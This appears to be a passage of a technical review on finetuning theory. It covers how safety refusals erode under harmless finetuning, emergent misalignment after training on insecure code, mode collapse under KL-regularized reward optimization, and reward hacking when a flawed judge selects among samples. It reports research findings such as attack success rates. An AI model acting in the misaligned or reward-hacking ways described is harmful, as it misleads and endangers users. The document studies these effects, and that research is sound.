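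### Do the law's assumptions hold?

There is good evidence that a few directions matter most. Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradients of different refusal examples lie in nearly the same small subspace, and that one example's gradient closely approximates the average over many.

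It is less clear whether these directions are highly sensitive in an aligned model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the largest eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. After finetuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, versus 1.2-fold in the comparison with science questions. A change that large casts doubt on treating λ as roughly constant.

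Lost refusals may also explain part of the rise. Guo and colleagues built their matrix from gradients on refusal answers, and those gradients are small when the model is already very likely to refuse. Any training that made refusals less likely would tend to make the gradients larger.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions that matter only for safety and found none. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights, then finetuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. For both maths skill and harmfulness, keeping only the part of each update in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of the same size. When they removed those directions from an update on mixed data, maths skill and harmfulness declined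 together.

The fourth-power law doesn't require directions that are exclusive to safety. But if the same directions are useful for ordinary learning, ordinary finetuning may move along them from the start, which makes the assumption of initial orthogonality less plausible. On the other hand, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the updates were no more concentrated in the alignment directions than in random ones, even though they measured finished updates, in which curvature coupling should already have produced some extra concentration. This isn't a direct test, though, because their directions came from weight changes and not from the Fisher matrix.

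The gradient inner products from the three-weight network are another way to check initial orthogonality. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 matched examples of secure code. It measured how often a random insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of broadly harmful answers than a random secure example did, which would be 50% by chance. Before finetuning on the insecure code, the figure was 43% for a Mistral model and 55% for a Qwen model. Afterwards it was 87% and 60%.

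This pattern is what we would expect if the gradient turned toward harmful behaviour during training, and the Mistral result is striking. But the test only ranks one kind of code against another, so both kinds could have overlapped with the sensitive subspace at the start. The signal also depends on the model. The figure fell to 25% when the finetuned Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model.

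Other results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct overlap matters in everyday finetuning. They used a small model, not finetuned on the data, to find the 20% of examples in a large instruction dataset whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Training without these examples lowered the success rate of an automated attack from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model and from 38% to 30% for a Llama model. If the early gradients carried no information about later damage, removing these examples should have helped no more than removing random ones.

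Guo and colleagues tried a similar selection with only 100 training examples, and found that low gradient overlap with harmful examples reduced the damage but was far from preventing it. The examples with the least overlap still raised the attack success rate of three Llama models to between 53% and 55%, compared with between 63% and 83% for random examples.

Curvature coupling could explain the remaining damage, but so could a general disruption of the model. In one of the Llama models, full finetuning on 100 examples also cut the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 69% to 55%. An expansion that assumes small weight changes may not apply to a run that lowers general performance this much.

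Curvature coupling is hard to measure because it requires second derivatives of the loss in a model with billions of weights. An easier test is to record the KL divergence from the aligned model on harmful prompts over many early steps at a constant learning rate. Plotted against the number of steps on logarithmic axes, the divergence should have a slope of 4 under the fourth-power law and 2 under direct overlap.

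### Theories of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. The fourth-power law could explain why such a model stops refusing harmful requests. It doesn't explain why the model would also offer malicious advice nobody asked for, since moving through a sensitive subspace can change behaviour in many ways.

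One simple explanation is that the inputs share a readout weight, v. If we extend the three-weight network to m training inputs, each with its own first-layer weight, and raise all their targets from 1 to 4, then v² minus the sum of the squared first-layer weights stays constant during training. Solving for v gives the final output on an input that training never used.

| Training inputs m | Output on the untrained input |
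|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 3.76 |

With 100 inputs, changing only the first-layer weights would require 100 separate changes of 3, a total distance of 30. Changing only v, which all the inputs share, would require moving a distance of 3. Gradient descent mostly changes v because every example pushes it in the same direction. If v represents how malicious a character the model plays, finetuning on many different examples of bad code could change the character more than any particular coding habit.

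Evidence from language models supports something like this shared weight. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, to compare models before and after finetuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features, and one for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly. Finetuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, which is consistent with much of the change lying in a few shared quantities.

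The change seems to involve several features rather than just one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 7% and 27% of the features shifted, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play all became stronger. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features of the normal assistant counteract emergent misalignment, so weakening them could matter as much as strengthening a toxic persona.

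Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, ask why training doesn't find a solution that is misaligned only on the narrow task. They could train a model to reach such a solution by adding a KL divergence penalty, but the broad solution, which is misaligned on other tasks too, had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances.

The three-weight network has a similar asymmetry. If training also requires the output on (0, 1) to stay at 1, the weights end at v = 1.91, b1 = 2.09 and b2 = 0.52, because b2 has to shrink to cancel the change in v. The weights move a total distance of 1.50, compared with 1.41 without the extra requirement. The network reaches zero loss both ways, so it reproduces the larger weight change needed for a narrow solution, but not the difference in loss that Soligo et al. measured.

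As Reddy and colleagues note, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) proposed a geometric explanation that doesn't need a persona. It is based on feature superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be orthogonal. If finetuning strengthens one feature by adding c times its direction to the network's internal activity, every other feature changes by c times the cosine of the angle between its own direction and that of the strengthened feature.

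For example, strengthening an "insecure code" feature by 10 units would strengthen a "deceive the user" feature by 3 if their cosine were 0.3. The narrow training data wouldn't correct this side effect, because they contain no examples in which deception would raise the loss. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, which would give an increase or decrease of about 0.16. Crowding alone therefore wouldn't explain a strong, consistent shift toward harm. The harmful features have to be closer to one another than random directions are, perhaps because they occur together in the pretraining text. In that case, superposition and a learned persona could be largely the same explanation.

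Several findings fit both accounts. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that finetuning on different narrow harmful tasks moves the weights in similar directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that narrow finetuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more alike when the two sets of prompts had produced overlapping activity before finetuning.

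The model's activity before finetuning also partly predicted how misaligned its answers to each test prompt would become, explaining 22% to 52% of the variance. In the three-weight network, the corresponding quantity is b2, which is fixed before finetuning and determines how strongly a change in v affects the output on the untrained input. If b2 were zero, that output would not change.

These are correlations, measured one layer at a time in models that the researchers finetuned with LoRA. Distinguishing between the accounts would require interventions, such as moving two features apart without weakening either and then repeating the finetuning. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

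## Why does optimizing a reward reduce the variety of outputs?

Language models finetuned on a reward often give less varied answers than their base models. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a model trained on human preferences for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and the model often gave the doctor the same name. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a few answers get nearly all the probability even though many others are equally good. Losing variety can also hurt problem-solving, because a model that always tries the same method will keep failing when a problem needs a different one.

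Some of this loss of variety would occur even with perfect training and an error-free reward, because the target distribution is less varied than the original model's.

### The ideal result of training

Training with a KL penalty looks for the output distribution π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. The best π is the closed form given earlier. To prove this, write it as

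p(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z,

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β·log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ p).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π = p is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and calls p the tilted distribution.

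Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. They use this reading to explain why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer.

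How much variety the penalty preserves depends on β. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this log-ratio to work out the target of training in three cases.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, optimization makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. A reward difference that no user would notice is therefore enough to effectively eliminate an answer.

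If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. For example, if the base model gives one correct answer a thousand times less often than another, the finetuned model will too.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, which one becomes more likely depends on β. In their example, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so the common answer starts out 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The odds of the rare answer over the common one are 0.8 at β = 0.15, 1.8 at β = 0.10 and 22 at β = 0.05. In their simulation, the preference flipped between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*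 (2026) suggests that such flips could explain seemingly sudden changes in behaviour during reward training. With two answers, though, the flip is a smooth crossover as β changes.

Penalizing the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), doesn't solve the problem, although people often expect it to preserve variety because it heavily penalizes dropping any answer that the reference policy gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy has a different formula, but answers with equal rewards still keep their relative odds from the reference policy, and a weak penalty still concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards.

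### A corrected reward

The log-ratio formula also shows how to change the reward so that all good answers end up equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for what counts as good and pick one good answer, z, as an anchor, usually the one that the reference policy gives most often. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

R(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and the rest keep their original rewards. The correction is larger for answers that were rarer to begin with. In the tilted distribution, the factor π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer gets the same probability as z.

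The first test of the correction used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to output 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. With the corrected reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the answer the base model preferred, so the others must have settled on 2. The tilted distribution can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because equal rewards should never make the less likely answer the more likely one. Something in the training process must have contributed.

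On open-ended chat prompts, a smaller Qwen model trained with the correction scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the penalty, on a second reward model not used in its training. Two standard methods scored 1.28 and 1.32. The correction also raised the number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.9 or 4.0 to 4.1 or 4.6, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve and stayed below the base model's. In a drug-design task, the correction produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules but did not consistently increase the variety of their structures. These gains are modest compared with what the formula predicts for perfect training.

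Making every good answer equally likely also discards useful information from the reference policy, which gives low probability to clumsy or ungrammatical text. If the reward doesn't penalize such text, the corrected model should produce it as often as fluent text.

### When collapse is a phase transition

For a fixed list of answers, the tilted distribution changes smoothly with β, so there is no critical β. But whole groups of answers, such as all those that express a particular viewpoint, can still disappear quickly as β falls. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves that if the best reward in a group is Δ below the best reward overall, the group's probability is at most exp(−Δ/β) times the ratio of the group's reference probability to that of the top-scoring answers. With a ratio of 1 and Δ = 0.5, this bound is 0.7% at β = 0.1 and 0.005% at β = 0.05.

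A phase transition is possible if the number of answers, M, grows without limit. Derrida's *The random energy model* solved the relevant problem around 1980 as a simplified model of a disordered magnet. Each state has an independent random energy, and low-energy states are more likely. As the temperature falls, the probability suddenly concentrates on a few states. To apply this to a language model, we can treat each answer as a state, its reward as minus its energy, and β as the temperature. The application to reward optimization that follows is an original calculation, not a published result.

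Suppose the reference policy gives M answers equal probability, and their rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. About M·exp(−x²/2) answers have a reward near xσ, ignoring factors that matter less. Each has a weight of exp(xσ/β) in the tilted distribution. High-reward answers have more weight but are rarer, and the product of the two expressions is largest at x = σ/β. The tilted model therefore mostly gives answers with a reward near σ²/β, and there are about

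M·exp(−σ²/(2β²))

of them. This number is enormous when β is large. It falls to one at

β = σ/√(2·log M),

where log is the natural logarithm. Below this threshold, the formula points to rewards so high that no answer has them, so the few answers with the highest actual rewards take most of the probability. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) gives the same threshold in different units. For a million answers, it is about 0.19σ.

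The order parameter is the participation ratio, the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, as *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass* (2017) explains. It is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same answer. In the limit of large M it is zero above the threshold, and below it the average is

1 − β/(threshold).

Its slope jumps at the threshold, so this is a true phase transition, though a continuous one. At half the threshold, two draws are identical half the time.

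Lowering β below the threshold reduces variety while adding almost no reward. When β is above the threshold, the average reward is σ²/β and the KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²). At the threshold, the KL divergence reaches log M, the maximum possible when the reference policy makes M answers equally likely, and the average reward is already close to the highest available.

These two formulas also give an average reward of σ·√(2·KL). Korbak and colleagues mention that reward in real training also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which their account didn't yet explain. This match is only weak support for the random energy model, because almost any reward distribution gives the same relationship when the KL divergence is small.

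Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and there are a million answers, that whole range is below the threshold. The formula gives a 47% chance of a repeated answer at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.01.

In practice the transition would be gradual, because its sharpness depends on log M, not M. A million answers correspond to a magnet with only 20 two-way spins. At β = σ, the tilted distribution is about as varied as an even choice among 370,000 answers, and at β = 0.5σ, among about 18,000. So a developer would see a steady loss of variety long before β reached the threshold. The formula also overestimates the highest reward among a million answers, giving about 5.3σ when the true average of that maximum is about 4.9σ.

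The threshold also depends on answer length. The number of plausible answers, M, grows exponentially with length, so log M grows in proportion to length. If log M is 100 and σ hasn't changed, the threshold is 0.07σ. The threshold stays fixed as answers get longer only if the variance of the reward also grows in proportion to length, as it might if each sentence contributed separately to the score.

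The least realistic assumption is that each answer's reward is independent of the others. Two paraphrases usually get similar scores, so probability would probably concentrate on many wordings of one idea rather than on one exact string. The result also depends on assuming that rewards follow a bell curve, which has a thin upper tail with a single best answer. If a fixed share of the answers tie for the highest reward, lowering β never makes probability concentrate on a few of them.

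Researchers have also applied the random energy model to other kinds of generated output. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses it to find when a partly formed image in an image generator becomes tied to a single training example. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) finds a similar transition in randomly generated grammars, where a few preferred rules come to dominate.

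### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to generate answers for people to compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for identity preference optimization, a method in which an answer's reward is its average chance of winning a comparison. Each round again produces a tilted distribution. Two settings link one round to the next. The first, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how closely the reference policy follows the latest model. The second, λ, is the share of comparison answers that come from that model.

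Suppose there are only two answers, and people prefer the first 60% of the time. Its average win rate is then 0.1 higher than the second's, whichever answers they compete against. At β = 0.1, one round of optimization multiplies the first answer's odds by e. If the reference policy is always the latest model (α = 1), each further round multiplies them by e again. Starting from equal odds, ten rounds raise the first answer's probability to 99.995%, which reduces variety as much as a single round with β = 0.01.

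The original model gives the two answers equal probability. If the reference policy stays partly anchored to that model, the first answer's log-odds settle at 1/(1 − α). Its final probability is then 73% for α = 0, 88% for α = 0.5 and 99.995% for α = 0.9.

Chen, He and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of answers that people rank consistently. When α and λ are below 1, the best answer's probability stays above a bound after a finite number of rounds, and this bound approaches one as λ/(β·(1 − α)) grows. The outputs can therefore nearly collapse to one answer in finitely many rounds. Complete collapse requires α = 1, and entropy, a standard measure of variety, reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

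With more than two answers, which ones are compared also matters. Nearly every good answer beats a terrible one, so comparisons with terrible answers barely separate the good ones. As the model improves, it generates more good answers for people to compare, and the gaps between the good answers' win rates widen. Training then concentrates more strongly on the best of them.

If preferences go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can cycle between answers instead of collapsing. Suppose each answer beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. An even mix is unstable when

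α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With a = 0.2, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, this holds even for a fixed reference policy. At β = 0.2, the even mix is unstable only if α is above about 0.82.

Chen, He and colleagues tested these predictions on human ratings of AI answers. They used the ratings to build 4,924 sets of four answers with consistent rankings and 118 with circular rankings. Larger α or λ/β lowered the final entropy in the consistent sets and strengthened the cycling in the circular ones. They ran the equations on these preferences for 3,000 rounds and did not train language models, so the test supports the assumptions about preferences more than those about training.

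### When the model cannot reach the ideal distribution

With a binary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), wrong answers disappear from the tilted distribution as β approaches zero, and correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer gives the same distribution.

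A real model might not be able to represent this tilted distribution. Training then finds the distribution the model can represent that has the smallest KL divergence to the tilted one. In this comparison, each percentage point of accuracy offsets 0.01/β nats of KL divergence from the base model. At β = 0.01, one point offsets a full nat, so a model may do better by giving up many correct answers to eliminate a few mistakes. It can easily avoid mistakes by repeating one memorized answer, but to cover all the correct answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every word.

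Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model can use all the preceding symbols to choose the next one, but the finetuned model can use only the previous symbol, so it must choose the third without access to the first. It can still reliably produce correct sequences by repeating one symbol.

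| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that the finetuned model drops. The limited model could have come much closer to the filtered model. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of answers. The distance from the filtered model was 0.67 at small β, while the best limited model that Dymetman found had a distance of 0.37. Training with a small β doesn't produce that model because it would make more mistakes.

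Collapse also occurred when the finetuned model had access to the whole sequence and could therefore represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, gradient ascent moved quickly toward a single correct answer and didn't recover. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so lowering β gradually may be safer than starting with a small value.

Dymetman recommends minimizing KL(filtered model ‖ π) instead, which becomes very large if the finetuned model gives even one correct answer almost no probability. This differs from the reversed penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues studied, which measures divergence from the reference policy rather than the filtered model. Dymetman's method requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation of it, which are hard to get when correct answers are rare.

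### Objective, exploration or overtraining?

Researchers disagree about which of several factors causes the loss of variety in practice. For rewards learned from human preferences, the objective alone could be enough. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the standard way of fitting a reward scores the preferred answer higher by log 4. Slocum and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time if the reference policy has no preference between the two.

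Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, while Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty prevents collapse. These views are compatible. Removing the penalty would make the collapse complete, but its single coefficient controls both how plausible answers stay under the reference policy and how varied they are. Slocum and colleagues use a separate coefficient for variety. Setting it to 1 would reproduce the 80/20 split. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, an intermediate value worked best, and the method produced more varied stories with far fewer nonsense words than more random sampling did.

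Under a binary reward, the ideal optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is greater than one. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that equal rewards can lead to a target with one dominant answer, but only if the base model already strongly favoured that answer. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, should therefore rise for every k on the training problems. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@k for large k fell below the base model's. The ideal optimum can't explain this drop, which has to come from limits of the model or the training process, or from poor generalization to new problems.

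*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points to limited exploration as a cause. Training can reward a correct answer only if the model produces it. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 20% appears at least once 83% of the time, but one with a probability of 1% appears only 8% of the time. In the paper's model, an answer that never appears keeps an estimated reward of 0. At β = 0.1, training then divides its odds relative to an equally correct answer that did appear by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training keeps drawing new samples, so a missed answer can still appear later, but this becomes less likely as its probability shrinks.

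Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias," in which the more likely correct answers gain more probability even if training samples every correct answer. But these gains are proportional to the original probabilities, so the correct answers' probabilities relative to one another don't change. This second bias therefore has no effect on the paper's own measure of variety among correct answers.

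Gai and colleagues' remedy subtracts a multiple of log π_ref(y) from the reward for correct answers only. If the multiple is β, the remedy has the same form as GX-Chen and colleagues' correction, although the two groups disagree about why variety falls. Gai and colleagues report that it improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Applying a similar bonus to all answers helped on an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions but hurt on a mathematics benchmark with few solutions. The improvements don't show which group is right about the cause, because a bonus for rare correct answers should help regardless of why those answers are rare.

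Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reject the exploration account. Their argument starts from the softmax gradient described earlier, in which each answer's own probability multiplies its update. If every answer has its own adjustable score, the log-odds of answers i and j change at the rate

pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average. A common correct answer therefore gains on a rare one even if their rewards are equal and training samples every answer.

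Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Solving the equations shows that by the time 99% of the answers are right, the first correct answer is about 14 times as likely as the second, up from twice as likely at the start. This ratio keeps growing after that, but slowly, because the gap between a correct answer's reward and the average reward shrinks as mistakes become rare.

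Whether collapse occurs can depend on the optimization algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable under any algorithm. For example, an algorithm that multiplied each answer's probability by exp(step size × a) and then rescaled would leave the odds at 2 to 1. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, but with a small β it may be too weak to undo the early drift, as in Dymetman's example.

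One proposed remedy divides each reward by the answer's estimated probability, which removes the advantage of common answers. On grids with several equally good targets, it brought the distribution of outcomes about nine times closer to the intended one in two dimensions, but only 29% closer in four.

Overtraining is the third proposed cause. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 20 passes (epochs) over the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Most of the later updates therefore came from problems it could already solve.

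They argue that once a problem has been solved in even one of eight attempts, further training on it usually doesn't improve pass@256. If the true success rate is 1/8, failing all 256 attempts is practically impossible. The one success may have been lucky, but even a true success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%. Further updates can raise pass@256 only a little, but they continue to concentrate probability on a few solutions.

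Updating the model only on problems with no observed successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates led to progressively larger declines. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't show that overtraining is a separate mechanism. Every sampled answer to the unsolved problems was wrong, so those updates could only make wrong answers less likely and had no correct answers to reinforce. The result therefore also fits Sinha and colleagues' account, in which training reduces variety by reinforcing correct answers that are already common.

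## When does an imperfect judge make more samples harmful?

Optimizing a reward can narrow a model's answers even when the reward is right, and optimizing harder can also make them worse when the reward is wrong. One way to optimize a reward is to sample several answers, score them with a judge (often a second language model), and return one with a high score. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) analyses a solvable version of this procedure.

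### A student with a spread of answers

The teacher is linear and the training labels have noise of variance σ², as in the earlier linear example. The student learns from n labelled examples by Bayesian linear regression. It starts with a bell-curve prior on each weight, centred on zero, and ends with a probability distribution over sets of weights. Its answers to each input therefore follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, which represents a language model that answers differently each time it is asked.

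The judge is another linear rule, with weights that differ from the teacher's. Its own answer to an input x is its target, μR. Selection has three steps:

1. Draw k answers from the student's distribution.
2. Give each answer y the reward −(y − μR)².
3. Return one of the answers, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/T).

The choice is almost random at a high temperature T and becomes best-of-k as T approaches zero. The error is the average squared distance between the returned answer and the teacher's noise-free answer, μT. The judge here is given, whereas a reward estimated from human comparisons also has sampling errors.

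Most of what follows depends on two signed distances. ΔT = m − μT is the distance from the truth μT to the mean answer m, and ΔR = m − μR is the distance from the judge's target μR to the mean answer. Their product is positive when the truth and the judge's target lie on the same side of the mean answer.

In the high-dimensional limit with more examples than weights, deterministic equivalents give m and s. If every input coordinate has variance S², m is the true answer times S²/(S² + R), where R is an effective penalty that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The prior pulls the weights toward zero, so m is always a little closer to zero than the true answer. s² is σ² plus the variance due to the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The formula for m leaves out the noise in the training labels, which is reasonable only if σ is small.

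### Why selection bears on training

This procedure optimizes at inference and does not change the student's weights, so every new question needs k new answers. But as k grows without limit, the returned answer follows the tilted distribution that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce, with T in place of β. In that limit, selection therefore has the same error as a perfectly trained model.

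With finite k, the match is approximate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the gap for the same softmax rule. In its example with three answers, ordinary best-of-k fell well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until k was about 50. The softmax rule came close at every k when its temperature was well chosen.

### When mild selection helps

At high temperature, exp(reward/T) is close to 1 + reward/T. Each answer's chance of being returned is then about 1/k, plus a small amount proportional to how far its reward is above the average of the k rewards. Selection therefore changes the expected squared error by 1/T times the covariance between squared error and reward within the sample. On average, the covariance in a sample of k answers is 1 − 1/k times the true covariance.

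To find the true covariance, write an answer as m + s·z, where z is a standard bell-curve variable. The squared error is ΔT² + 2·ΔT·s·z + s²·z², and the reward is minus the same expression with ΔR in place of ΔT. Since z has variance 1, z² has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance is −2s²·(s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR). The error is therefore approximately

ΔT² + s² − (2s²/T)·(1 − 1/k)·(s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR).

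The first two terms together are the error of a single answer. More samples reduce the error if s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR is positive and increase it if that sum is negative.

Suppose the student's answers average 10 with s = 1, the truth is 11, and T = 40. Then ΔT = −1, and a single answer has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. If the judge's target is 14, ΔR is −4 and the bracket is 1 + 8 = 9. Two samples lower the error to about 1.78, and many samples lower it to about 1.55. If the judge's target is 8, ΔR is 2 and the bracket is 1 − 4 = −3. Two samples then raise the error to about 2.08, and many samples raise it to 2.15.

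Both judges are wrong by 3, but the first judge's error is in a direction that corrects the student's mistake. Mild selection does harm only if the truth and the judge's target are on opposite sides of the mean answer and the product of their distances from it exceeds s²/2. A wide spread of answers gives some protection because it includes answers that are far from both the truth and the judge's target.

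The covariance argument holds for any reward and any distribution of answers, not just bell curves. Mild selection helps if better answers to the same question tend to get higher rewards. If answers are simply right or wrong, the right ones must score higher on average. The comparison has to be within each question because a judge's scores can correlate with quality across questions just by being higher on easy ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 that captured only 21% of the possible gain from choosing among four answers.

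### Unlimited samples and the best temperature

With unlimited samples, the error has an exact form at any temperature. Multiplying the student's bell curve by exp(reward/T) gives another bell curve. Its mean has moved a fraction

f = 2s²/(2s² + T)

of the way from m to the judge's target, and its variance is (1 − f)·s². The error is therefore

(ΔT − f·ΔR)² + (1 − f)·s².

The table applies this formula to the example, where a single answer has an error of 2.

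| Judge's target | Error at T = 40 | Lowest error at any T | Error as T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the truth) | 1.86 | 0, as T → 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.77 | 0.44, at T = 1.2 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.61 | 0.73, at T = 5.1 | 9 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 2, with no selection | 9 |

As T approaches zero, f approaches 1, and the returned answer converges to the judge's target, whatever the student's original predictions were. The only remaining error is the judge's squared error, (μR − μT)². Unlimited best-of-k therefore beats a single answer only if this error is below ΔT² + s². In the example, the judge's target must be within 1.41 of the truth.

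This requirement is stricter than the one for mild selection. In terms of the two distances, s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR must exceed ΔR², whereas for mild selection it only has to exceed zero. A judge that meets only the milder requirement, like the one with a target of 14, improves the answers when selection is mild and makes them worse when it is hard.

The best temperature balances two effects of stronger selection. The spread narrows, and the mean answer moves, in this case first toward the truth and then past it. The error is lowest at f = (s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR)/(2·ΔR²), if this lies between 0 and 1. Halder and Pehlevan derive a best temperature for any k above 2 from the first two terms of a high-temperature series, but their formula is accurate only when T is much larger than s². For the judge at 14 with unlimited samples, it gives a best temperature of 11.1 instead of 5.1.

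The exact error is an upward-curving quadratic in f, so it has at most one minimum. If the error rises as soon as selection begins, it keeps rising as selection gets stronger. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for several selection methods, under mild conditions and with a bounded true reward. As selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in only one direction or peaks at exactly one intermediate strength. In the solvable model, the error varies smoothly with T and the judge's weights, so the change from help to harm is a crossover.

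### Why there can be a finite best k

At a fixed high temperature, the second term of the series explains why more samples can eventually hurt. Let t = T/(2s²), C1 = s² + 2·ΔT·ΔR and C2 = C1 + ΔR². The change in error due to selection is then about

−(C1/t)·(1 − 1/k) + (C2/t²)·(1 − 1/k)·(1 − 2/k).

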